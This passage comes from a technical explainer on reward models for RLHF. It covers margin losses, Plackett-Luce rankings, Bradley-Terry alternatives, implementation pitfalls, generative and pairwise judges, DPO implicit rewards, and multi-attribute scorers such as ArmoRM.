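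Suppose the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one. Without a margin term, the loss is 0.31 and the update has size 0.27. With m = 3, the value for "significantly better" in the larger of Meta's two settings, the loss is 2.13 and the update has size 0.88. The model therefore has to widen the gap much further before the pair has little effect on training.

Meta found that accuracy on its own helpfulness test set was 62.5% with no margin, 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. Large margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on the "significantly better" pairs but lowered it from 54.5% to 54.3% on pairs that annotators could barely separate. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and Meta noted that reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to this kind of change. Margins make the scores harder to interpret too, because a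 difference of 1 no longer corresponds to a 73% preference.

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) likewise concludes that a margin must be large enough to separate good responses from bad ones without exaggerating subtle differences. It proposes setting each margin from the reward model's own confidence, which avoids paying people for strength ratings. Leaving margins out is a reasonable default, since the gain was only half a point and Meta dropped the term for Llama 3.

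### Several ranked responses to one prompt

InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. Shuffling these pairs in with the rest of the data makes the model overfit, because a single epoch updates it on every response eight times.

According to Lambert, Ouyang and colleagues solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses. Each prompt then contributes one combined update, however many responses it has. This also saves computation, because the backbone can process each of the nine responses once and reuse the scores, instead of processing two responses for each of 36 pairs.

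For some prompts in Llama 3's data, annotators edited the chosen response to improve it, which gave three responses ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. Meta placed the prompt and all its responses in a single row of text, in random order, instead of repeating the prompt for each response. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calls this an approximation to scoring the responses separately and reports that it made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

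The Plackett-Luce model handles a ranking as a whole. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. For K responses in ranked order,

P(ranking) = ∏ₖ exp(rₖ) / [exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)]

Say three responses score 2, 1 and 0. The first has a 67% chance of being picked from all three, and the second then has a 73% chance of beating the third, so the ranking has a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 0.72. The formula gives a proper probability for the whole ranking, whereas adding up pairwise losses treats the pairs as independent even though they share responses. The developers of the Starling chat models used a loss of this kind. Many public datasets offer only two responses per prompt, and for those the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

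### Keeping the scores centred

Because only score differences affect the loss, the scores can all drift up or down during training, which is awkward for anyone who wants to set a threshold or average the outputs of several scorers. A common remedy adds a small penalty:

λ · (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

With λ at 0.01, a pair scored 101 and 100 has a penalty of 404, and a pair scored 0.5 and −0.5 has none. The penalty pushes both scores by the same amount in the same direction, so on a single pair it moves the midpoint without changing the gap. It can interfere with ranking when a response appears in several pairs. If A, B and C are all compared with one another, every pair can sum to zero only if all three score zero, so the penalty works against ranking them, though a small λ limits this effect.

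The penalty doesn't make scores comparable between prompts, since two excellent essays and two terrible ones would both average near zero. Comparable scores require some kind of absolute label. Meta had such labels for safety, because annotators who chose between responses also marked them as safe or unsafe. According to *Llama 2*, an extra loss term based on these labels raised the share of unsafe responses that scored below zero from 73.0% to 90.4%, and raised pairwise accuracy from 63.7% to 64.5%. A score of zero in that reward model is therefore an approximate boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

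### Whether a scorer needs Bradley-Terry at all

Bradley and Terry designed their method for contestants who meet many times, but in a typical preference dataset each response appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, which used 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 language models. Estimating N separate scores requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but N responses arranged in pairs supply only N/2.

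A reward model gets around the shortage by calculating scores from features of the text instead of estimating each score separately, so a comparison of two pancake recipes also helps it score other recipes. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the estimated score differences approach the true ones. The proof assumes that true quality varies smoothly with the features and that few pairs are extremely one-sided.

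The exact Bradley-Terry formula is harder to justify. It follows if each annotator adds a personal bias to the true quality of each response, and the difference between two such biases has a logistic distribution. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which predicts very similar choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic model.

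Sun and colleagues argue that for many purposes a scorer needs only order consistency, their term for always giving the truly better of two responses the higher score. Best-of-n sampling, for example, keeps only the top-scoring response, so it picks the same one whether three candidates score 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 50. On this view, Bradley-Terry solves a harder problem than necessary by estimating the probability of each choice.

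Their alternative is to train an ordinary classifier on individual responses, each labelled 1 if it won its comparison and 0 if it lost. Any classification method can learn to predict the label, and its output before conversion to a probability serves as the score. In effect, the score estimates how likely a response is to beat a typical opponent. These labels are cruder than the original comparisons, since a mediocre response that beat a terrible one gets a 1 and a good response that lost to an excellent one gets a 0. Ideally, such cases average out over many examples.

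Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. They trained lightweight scorers on fixed features from six small language models and measured quality by best-of-500 sampling. They used existing reward models in place of both the human annotators and the final judge, which let them control how many labels were wrong. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance dropped less as the error rate rose from 5% to 38%, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

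Human labels probably contain more errors than that, which seems to favour the classifier. But the errors in these experiments came from a formula that depended only on the size of the quality gap. Human errors also follow shared habits, such as being impressed by links, and neither method corrects for those. The scorers also used fixed features, whereas most developers retrain the whole backbone. The runs show that a classifier can compete, but not which loss is better for a full-sized reward model.

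Sun and colleagues prove that a scorer whose ordering agrees closely enough with noisy labels will also agree with the true ordering, but their proof requires the scorer to match more than 85% of the labels. InstructGPT's reward models matched about 72%, so the guarantee doesn't cover data like InstructGPT's.

Order is also not enough for every use. Reinforcement learning with PPO averages rewards, so the size of the scores matters. Suppose one policy always writes responses that score 2, while another scores 0 half the time and 3 the other half. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Replacing every score s with exp(s) keeps all the rankings the same, but now the second policy has the higher average, 10.5 against 7.4. Doubling every score also halves the relative weight of the KL penalty. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to sampling methods such as best-of-n and to contextual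 bandits, a simpler setting in which the system makes one choice and receives its reward. Malik and colleagues cite a related finding by Razin and colleagues, that how well reinforcement learning works depends on the spread of scores among a policy's responses to a prompt as well as on the reward model's accuracy.

The same experiments also tested an unusual kind of comparison, between responses to two different prompts. Scorers trained on these comparisons did better than those trained on same-prompt pairs, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more, which makes the better one easier to identify. In principle, these comparisons would also determine the offsets between prompts, which same-prompt pairs can't do. But the annotators were reward models, not people, and any two of their scores can be compared. A person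 may have no clear basis for deciding whether a pancake recipe is better than an answer about tax.

### Common faults and how they show

The loss takes one line of code. Lambert writes that most of the difficulty is in loading the data correctly and distributing training over many machines. Mistakes in preparing the text rarely stop the program, so a developer has to know what to look for.

A scorer can fail because it is used with the wrong chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. If the finished system uses a different template from the one used in training, or leaves out the marker at the end of the response, the head receives hidden states unlike those it learned from. The scorer then does well in the training code's own tests but noticeably worse in use. Running the same hundred pairs through both systems will confirm the problem. The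 tokens should be identical, and the scores should match except for rounding.

The scorer reads the wrong token if the code takes the last position in a padded row, because that position holds padding for every text except the longest in the batch. The scores may still look plausible, since the padding token's hidden state can draw on the text before it, but they will depend on the other texts in the batch. Scoring a short response alone and then again beside a much longer one tests for this error.

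Padding on the left causes a different problem. Lambert's sample code counts the real tokens and uses the count to find the last one, which works only if the filler comes after the text. If four filler tokens come before a six-token text, the code reads the text's second token. That token is normally part of the prompt, so the score can't reflect anything in the response. The training loss then stays close to 0.69, the value for two equal scores.

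When a reward model overfits, its loss usually keeps falling on the training pairs while rising on held-out pairs. Held-out accuracy can stay steady for a while after that, because a few confident mistakes are enough to raise the average loss. For example, a pair has a loss of 3.05 if the model scores the rejected response 3 points above the preferred one.

The held-out pairs will hide the problem if they share prompts with the training set. This happens easily when each prompt has several responses and the developer splits the data at random by pair. A response that won two comparisons in training will probably win a third in the test, which inflates the measured accuracy. When two annotators agree about 73% of the time, a scorer that matches 95% of individual human choices was almost certainly trained on some form of the test material. The developer can prevent this by splitting the data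 by prompt, so that all the responses to a prompt fall on the same side.

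## Choosing another kind of scorer

The standard reward model scores one response at a time, giving a single number and no explanation. Some alternatives compare two responses directly, write out their reasoning, or predict a range of scores. A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a scorer.

### Reading both responses at once

A pairwise-input model, such as PairRM or PairPM, reads the prompt and two responses as a single text, and its head outputs the probability that people prefer the first response. Such a model can compare the responses directly. If they give different dates for the same event, for instance, it can detect that at least one is wrong.

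The order of the responses affects the result, because a language model that reads from left to right processes the second response in light of the first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that shuffling the order during training reduces this effect but leaves the predictions highly asymmetric. Users can run each pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the computation. The number of pairs adds even more computation, since comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 runs, while a standard reward model needs 16.

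### Preferences that form a cycle

A pairwise-input model can also represent preferences that no single score can, such as the cycle in the section on labels, where two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds preference means a score gap of ln 2, or 0.69, so the scores would have to satisfy

s(A) − s(B) = 0.69
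s(B) − s(C) = 0.69
s(C) − s(A) = 0.69

The left sides add up to zero because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, but the right sides add up to 2.08. The three differences can't all be positive, because they always add up to zero.

A cycle also changes which policy is best. A policy that always gives A loses to C two thirds of the time, while one that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent. The second policy is a Nash equilibrium, and several training methods, including the one in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), aim for such an equilibrium instead of the highest score.

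The General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, can represent cycles without reading responses in pairs. It gives each response a list of numbers. In the smallest version, response A gets (a₁, a₂), response B gets (b₁, b₂), and the score for A over B is

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

The logistic function turns this score into a probability. Swapping the responses only reverses the sign, so their order can't bias the verdict.

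The model can represent the cycle by placing the three responses at equal distances around a circle, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The scores for A over B, B over C and C over A are then all 0.87, which predicts a 70% preference each time. A small network that takes the prompt as input can rescale these scores, and a factor of 0.8 lowers each prediction to two thirds. If every response has 1 as its second number, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Larger versions use more numbers per response, but the backbone still processes each response only once, and the comparisons are simple arithmetic.

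Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a limitation. In the two-number version, a response can beat only those in the half-circle on one side of it. A, B and C surround the centre, so no fourth response can beat all three, even if everyone prefers it. Using more numbers helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed quantity of numbers, some cycle still leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. Their solution is to add an ordinary score:

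s(D over A) = r(D) − r(A) + cyclic term

If D has an ordinary score of 2, the others have 0, and the cyclic term never exceeds 0.8 in size, D leads each of them by at least 1.2. The model then predicts that at least 77% of people prefer D to any one of the others.

### How often cycles occur

None of these papers measures how often people's choices form cycles. Liu and colleagues say human preferences are often intransitive, meaning they can form cycles, but don't give a rate. Most preference datasets couldn't provide one. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and many datasets have only two. Pairs derived from average ratings, as in UltraFeedback, can't form cycles either, because averages can always be ranked from lowest to highest.

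*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a cycle rate of 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model acting as a judge.

Ordinary mistakes could produce a rate like this. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each comparison independently goes wrong with probability e. A cycle appears if only the comparison of A with C is wrong, or if only that comparison is right, so

P(cycle) = (1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

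An error rate of about 12% would account for the Llama 3 figure. For human annotators who agree 73% of the time, the equal-difficulty calculation in the section on labels gives an error rate of about 16%. Errors at that rate would produce cycles in about 13% of triples, even if nobody has a circular preference. To find real cycles, researchers would need many judgements of each pair in a triple.

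*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for why cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. The argument splits the responses into separate small groups, each with at least a fixed chance of containing a cycle. For example, if three people rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle 1 time in 18. Sixteen responses contain five separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 25%. But real rankings aren't random, since people agree that some responses are bad.

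The experiments also don't show that these scorers are useful because they model cycles. On four artificial datasets, the General Preference Model predicted every choice correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63%. But Zhang and colleagues built the cycles in those datasets from UltraFeedback's ratings, so the results show that the model can represent cycles but don't show how people choose. One cycle, for instance, ranked honesty above truthfulness, truthfulness above helpfulness, and helpfulness above honesty.

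The General Preference Model also did better on RewardBench, averaging 82.3% against 74.9% with a 2-billion-parameter backbone and 91.9% against 90.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench compares a chosen response with a rejected one, so it doesn't test for cycles, and the gain probably comes from something else, such as the more flexible head. Zhang and colleagues also tried four sizes of the model and highlighted the best result for each backbone. Huang and colleagues report that their combined model gained 1.23% on RewardBench 2 with the smaller backbone.

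Policies trained against the General Preference Model won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model, than policies trained against the Bradley-Terry scorer. They also wrote longer responses, which such judges tend to favour. With win rates corrected for length, the Bradley-Terry policies did better in all four configurations after three rounds of training. In one configuration, the General Preference Model policy led by 45.6% to 42.1% before the correction and trailed by 36.1% to 40.0% after it.

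### Reward models that write a judgement

A generative reward model usually reads two responses and writes which one is better. Training can use the same loss as ordinary text prediction,

L = −log P(correct label | instructions, prompt, both responses)

where the label is a token such as "A" or "B". Many of these models write out their reasoning before they give the label.

The simplest version is a general-purpose language model with instructions for judging and no preference training. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training adds, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and three benchmarks. With instructions alone, the model averaged 71.9%. Supervised training on verdicts raised this to 76.0%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts raised it to 79.2%. Writing a reflection before the final verdict helped the model trained with reinforcement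 learning most, adding 3.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the untrained model and 0.4 for the supervised one.

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, both from 2025, are two influential trained judges. DeepSeek-GRM writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques the responses against them and gives numerical scores. Because each run can produce a different critique, users can run it several times and combine the scores. RM-R1 is trained first on examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts.

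A judge can pick the right response for a bad reason. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, argue that rewarding only the verdict encourages this, because length or formatting is often enough to guess the label. Their judge first lists the differences between the responses and marks each one as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, applies them to both responses and gives a verdict. During training, a second model compares the listed differences and criteria with reference evidence from checked examples. The reward is

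reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (share of the reference evidence matched)

so a correct verdict with irrelevant reasons earns nothing. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 81.1% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 77.7% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. Chen and colleagues say that it surpasses all open-source reward models, but their comparison leaves out some strong scalar ones. The figures that Zhu and colleagues give for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scorer average 82.6% on the same two benchmarks.

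### Why better rankings can make weak rewards

A model that judges responses better does not necessarily provide a better reward. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model with the same backbone on the same 40,500 pairs from HelpSteer3. The generative model ranked responses significantly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but it had the advantage of also training on the annotators' written reasons, which the scalar model did not use.

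Most of the lead disappeared when the models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. For the generative model, the reward was the probability that it preferred the policy's response to a reference response from the same policy. In the setting where the policy reasoned before answering, results on AlpacaEval 2.0 were as follows:

| Source of the reward | 3-billion-parameter reward model | 8-billion-parameter reward model |
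|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Generative model's probability | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Generative model's wins against other samples | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Generative model's wins against fixed responses | 35.8% | 39.4% |

The policy scored 27.4% before reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues blame the conversion of a comparison into a probability. Once the judge has written "response A is better because…", the probability of the label "A" is close to 1, whether A is slightly better or much better. The probability also reflects the judge's confidence, which is different from the size of the quality gap. For example, a judge can be almost certain that one of two excellent responses contains a small mistake that the other doesn't.

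If four of eight responses beat the reference and the probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, GRPO reinforces the four winners almost equally, so the policy learns little about which of them is best. Removing the written reasoning should have made the probabilities less extreme, but it changed the results only from 31.4% to 32.4% and from 35.8% to 35.1%. So extreme probabilities are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

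The remedy is to count how many comparisons each response wins. In the first version, the judge compares the policy's responses with one another, and each response earns a reward proportional to the number it beats. With eight responses and no ties or cycles, the win counts run from 7 down to 0, so even the two best responses get different rewards. If the verdicts form a cycle, the method looks for the ranking that overrides the fewest of them. The second version compares each response with a fixed set of responses, called anchors, from a reference policy. This keeps the standard the same throughout training, whereas anchors from the current policy would improve as the policy did.

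Taking a majority vote over eight judgements of each comparison helped further, raising the score from 39.4% to 41.3% with the larger reward model and anchors. Using more anchors also helped at first, but the benefit levelled off, and performance sometimes fell slightly with 256 anchors.

Some of the gain may come from making more comparisons, since the version with eight anchors needs eight judgements per response and the probability method needs one. The results also don't include a scalar model with its scores converted into ranks, so they don't separate the effect of ranking from that of the generative judge. Language models judged AlpacaEval and also chose which version of each policy to test, so the experiment doesn't establish how much people would prefer the new policies.

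### Writing a reflection only when the first verdict is uncertain

Writing hundreds of tokens about an obvious choice is wasteful. CAMEL first gives a one-token verdict and calculates its confidence as

c = | log P(A) − log P(B) |

If c is below a threshold, the model writes a reflection and then gives a final verdict. The default threshold is 5, so it skips the reflection only when it gives its first choice a probability of at least 99.3%.

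CAMEL takes the judge's probability before any reasoning and uses it only to decide whether the verdict needs checking. On the training data, most of the wrong verdicts were low-confidence ones. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that the judge's probability is a poor reward, because the probability can help detect likely mistakes without measuring how much better one response is.

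A model that has just written "A" could easily write a reflection that defends A. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues included every training pair twice, once with "A" as the forced first verdict and once with "B". The reward depended only on the final verdict, +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong, so in one of the two cases the model had to reverse its first verdict to earn +1.

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
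|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reflects | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Reflects when uncertain | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always reflects | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

Reflecting only when uncertain achieved about 70% of the average gain. It made the most sense on RewardBench, where the fast verdicts were usually right and always reflecting added only 0.4 points more. The paper's headline figure of 82.9% comes from the version that always reflects, which doesn't reduce how much text the model writes.

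The forced first verdicts may matter less than the paper suggests. A version without them that always reflected averaged 82.7%, 0.2 points lower, and scored higher on JudgeBench. The main evidence for CAMEL is its accuracy on benchmark pairs, so it is unclear how well its verdicts would work as rewards.

### Predicting a range of scores

A single score can't distinguish a response that everyone rates 3 out of 5 from one that half of people rate 1 and half rate 5, because both average 3. Distributional heads predict the spread of ratings as well as the average, still in one pass through the backbone.

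The quantile reward model (QRM), from Dorka's *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024), predicts several points in the distribution, such as the rating that 10% of ratings fall below. Each point has its own loss. For the 90% point, a prediction that is 1 too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and one that is 1 too high adds 0.1. The average loss is lowest when 90% of the ratings lie below the prediction. Because the model doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution, it can represent opinions that split into two groups.

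In 2024, Lou, Yan and colleagues introduced the uncertainty-aware reward model (URM), which predicts an average for each attribute and a spread that describes variation in the ratings. Predictions can also be uncertain because the scorer was trained on little similar text. To estimate this second kind of uncertainty, Lou and colleagues trained several copies of the model and measured how much their predictions differed. Collecting more labels can reduce this uncertainty, but it won't make people with different tastes agree.

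Developers can use the spread to avoid risky responses. Suppose response A has an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while B has an average of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A standard scorer picks A. A cautious system that subtracts one standard deviation picks B, because B then scores 2.9 and A scores 2.0. Dorka reports that training with a similar preference for caution led to fewer extremely bad responses. Developers can also send uncertain cases to human labellers or give those cases less weight in training. Lou and colleagues found that their scores were more reliable when the estimated uncertainty was low.

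These heads usually learn from ratings, so they need more than a record of which response won. Most datasets have only one or a few ratings per response, so the model has to infer the spread from ratings of similar responses. A wide spread may reflect careless labelling as well as real disagreement.

### Using a DPO policy as a scorer

DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs, but the result also contains a reward model. The reason lies in the KL-penalised objective from the first section. For a given reward r, the policy that maximises it is

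π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when those responses are compared. The rest is the implicit reward, which is higher the more training has raised a response's probability. DPO uses this reward in the usual Bradley-Terry loss in place of a scorer's output.

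For example, suppose training with β = 0.1 has made response A twenty times as likely as before and response B half as likely. Their implicit rewards are 0.30 and −0.07, and the gap of 0.37 predicts that 59% of people prefer A. A may still be less likely than B, because the reward measures how much training changed each response's probability.

A developer who already has a DPO policy can use it to label new pairs without training a separate scorer. Scoring each response takes two model runs, one with the trained policy and one with the starting policy. The resulting score, called the implicit reward, also tends to transfer less well to new kinds of data than a standard reward model's score. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. Both fitted the training data about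 equally well, but across five tests on unfamiliar data the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower.

### The cost of ranking 16 responses

The table below counts one model run on one input as a call. Calls that process two responses take longer than calls that process one. With a 100-token prompt and 500-token responses, a scalar reward model processes 9,600 tokens to score all 16 responses, while a pairwise-input model processes 132,000 to compare every pair once. Generating text is slower still because the model produces tokens one at a time.

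For judges that reason before giving a verdict, the estimates use the 900 to 1,100 tokens per verdict that Zhu and colleagues measured for a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. Sorting the responses avoids comparing every pair, but it assumes that the verdicts don't form cycles. Comparing 16 responses with eight anchors takes 128 judgements, more than the 120 needed to compare every pair. Majority voting over eight judgements would multiply both the calls and the generated tokens by eight.

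| Scorer | Model calls | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 16 | 0 |
| Distributional head | 16 | 0 |
| General Preference Model, with or without an added score | 16 | 0 |
| Implicit reward of a DPO policy | 32 | 0 |
| Pairwise-input model, every pair | 120, or 240 in both orders | 0 |
| Generative judge, verdict only, every pair | 120 | 120 |
| CAMEL, every pair | 120 | 120, plus reflections and final verdicts on uncertain pairs |
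| Generative judge that reasons first, merge sort | Up to 49 | Up to about 44,000 to 54,000 |
| Generative judge that reasons first, every pair | 120 | About 108,000 to 132,000 |
| Generative judge that reasons first, eight existing anchors | 128 | About 115,000 to 141,000 |

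## Adding attribute scores and combining them

A multi-objective reward model scores each response separately on several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. These scores help show why one response beat another, which a single score doesn't. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning still need one number per response, so the developer also has to choose a scalarisation rule to combine the attribute scores into one.

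Developers can get attribute scores by training a separate model for each attribute, putting several heads on one backbone, or having a language model judge responses against written criteria one at a time.

### Separate models for helpfulness and safety

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because these goals can conflict. For example, instructions for making a bomb may be what the user asked for and still be unsafe. Annotators compared responses under separate guidelines for each goal, and for safety, Meta told them to focus on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

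Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models were each more accurate on their own test set. On helpfulness, the helpfulness model picked the preferred response 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety, the safety model got 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Meta suggested that tension between the two goals may make it hard for a single model to score both well, but these results don't include a model trained equally for both. The helpfulness model was also trained on some safety comparisons and was only 1.7 points behind on safety, so using separate models may not have improved accuracy much there.

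In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected both kinds of label for the same pairs of responses. Crowd workers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the two responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. With a single overall label, each worker would have had to decide which goal mattered more. *BeaverTails* (2023), the dataset paper whose labelling method they followed, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness score and the safety label, which is a reason to keep the two separate.

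The second model in Safe RLHF is a cost model, whose score rises with harm. For each pair, its loss is

L = −log σ(c_worse − c_better) − log σ(s_worse · c_worse) − log σ(s_better · c_better)

Here c is the cost, "worse" means the more harmful response, and s is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. An unsafe response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, which lets a developer set a limit on cost.

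### Several heads on one backbone

Scoring a response with two separate models takes two full runs. Heads that share a backbone produce all their scores in one run, and each extra linear head on an 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone adds only about 4,000 weights.

These heads save computation but need more labeling, since they usually learn from ratings on every attribute. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset has 10,679 prompts with two responses each, according to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), and five attribute ratings per response. Even with one annotator per response, that makes about 107,000 ratings, whereas choosing between the two responses to each prompt would take 10,679 labels. The annotators also need written standards. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a response gets the top correctness score of 4 only if it is completely accurate with no necessary detail missing. A response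 with a little missing but nothing misleading gets 3, and one that mixes correct and incorrect information gets 2.

Training can then use multi-output regression, which minimises the squared error summed over the attributes:

L = Σᵢ (wᵢ · h − rᵢ)²

where h is the hidden state at the last token, wᵢ holds the weights of head i, and rᵢ is the annotator's rating for that attribute. If the ratings are 0.75 and 0.50 and the model predicts 0.65 and 0.70, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Because this loss depends on the scores themselves, scores for different prompts are comparable, as far as annotators applied the same standards.

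### Written criteria, judged one at a time

A fixed set of attributes can't cover everything that matters for a given prompt. A good answer about a medicine might need to give the maximum daily dose and warn about alcohol, but an attribute like "helpfulness" doesn't specify either requirement. A rubric lists such criteria, and a language model judges the response against each one, often as pass or fail. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, traces the idea to educational assessment, where marking criteria separately was meant to stop an examiner's general impression from influencing every mark.

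A rubric can work with an existing language model as judge, so it may need no preference labels. Most of the work is in writing and applying the criteria. Experts write good criteria, but they are slow and expensive. Language models are cheaper, though the quality of their criteria depends on the model's knowledge of the subject. If a rubric stays the same throughout reinforcement learning, the policy also has time to learn to produce responses that meet the wording of the criteria without being better. Some methods revise the criteria as the policy changes, which adds computation and can make training less stable.

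In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a shared bank of criteria instead of writing new ones for every prompt. A language model proposed criteria to distinguish chosen from rejected responses in HelpSteer3. A small network learned to pick suitable criteria using only the prompt, and each criterion was given a learned weight. When comparing two responses, the system uses six criteria per prompt. For each criterion, a judge model marks both responses as pass or fail and picks the better response. The difference between a pass and a fail counts as 1 and the preference as 0.25, so each criterion contributes up to 1.25 in favor of either response before weighting.

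They tested this on RubricBench, a set of pairs whose superficial features often mislead judges. The judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 55.2% with no rubric, 59.0% with criteria it wrote itself, 82.8% with the learned bank and 83.1% with criteria written by people. Splitting the judgement into criteria therefore helped very little unless they were the right criteria. Human criteria did clearly better than the learned bank on safety, at 92.5% against 83.8%. The differences would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, where a judge without a rubric makes fewer mistakes.

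| Source of the scores | Labels needed | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Preference pairs for each attribute | One full run per attribute and response |
| Several heads | Usually a rating on each attribute | One run per response |
| Rubric | None for an existing judge with generated criteria; expert time or preference pairs for better ones | Usually one judgement per criterion and response, or per criterion and pair |

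Ranking 16 responses takes 16 runs of one model with several heads, or 32 runs if two separate models each score every response. A judge applying six criteria makes 96 judgements if it reads one response at a time, and 720 if it compares every pair.

### How ArmoRM produces 19 scores

ArmoRM is an 8-billion-parameter reward model with 19 heads and a learned rule for weighting them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They started from a Llama 3 scorer trained with Bradley-Terry and replaced its single head with the 19, using ratings from eight datasets.

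| Dataset | Examples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safety |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Overall score |
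| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Overall score from a judge model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | None of its own; adds to UltraFeedback's instruction-following |

Combining the datasets raised three problems. Their scales differed, so the team rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1. A 3 on HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4 became 0.75, and the safe and unsafe labels in BeaverTails became 1 and 0. Some attributes had similar names, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer and in UltraFeedback. The team kept these separate because HelpSteer's ratings came from about 200 people in the United States and UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4, under different instructions. No example had ratings for all 19 attributes, so the team computed the loss only on the attributes that had been rated.

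The backbone stayed frozen during training, and each head's weights appear in only one term of the sum, so fitting all 19 heads together is the same as running 19 separate linear regressions. The team computed the hidden states once, saved them, and fitted the heads on a CPU.

Freezing the backbone also prevents training on one attribute from improving the score for another. Ratings for honesty have no effect on the truthfulness score, because the two heads share no trainable weights. If the backbone's features don't distinguish readable code from unreadable code, the readability head can't learn to do so, however many ratings it is trained on.

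### How the gate chooses the weights

ArmoRM combines its scores with a gating network, or gate, which assigns a weight to each attribute based on the prompt. The gate's input is the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The backbone processes text from left to right, so this hidden state doesn't depend on the response, and the backbone already computes it when scoring the response. The gate passes the hidden state through three layers of 1,024 units each, with about 6 million parameters in all. A softmax then makes the 19 outputs positive and scales them to add up to 1.

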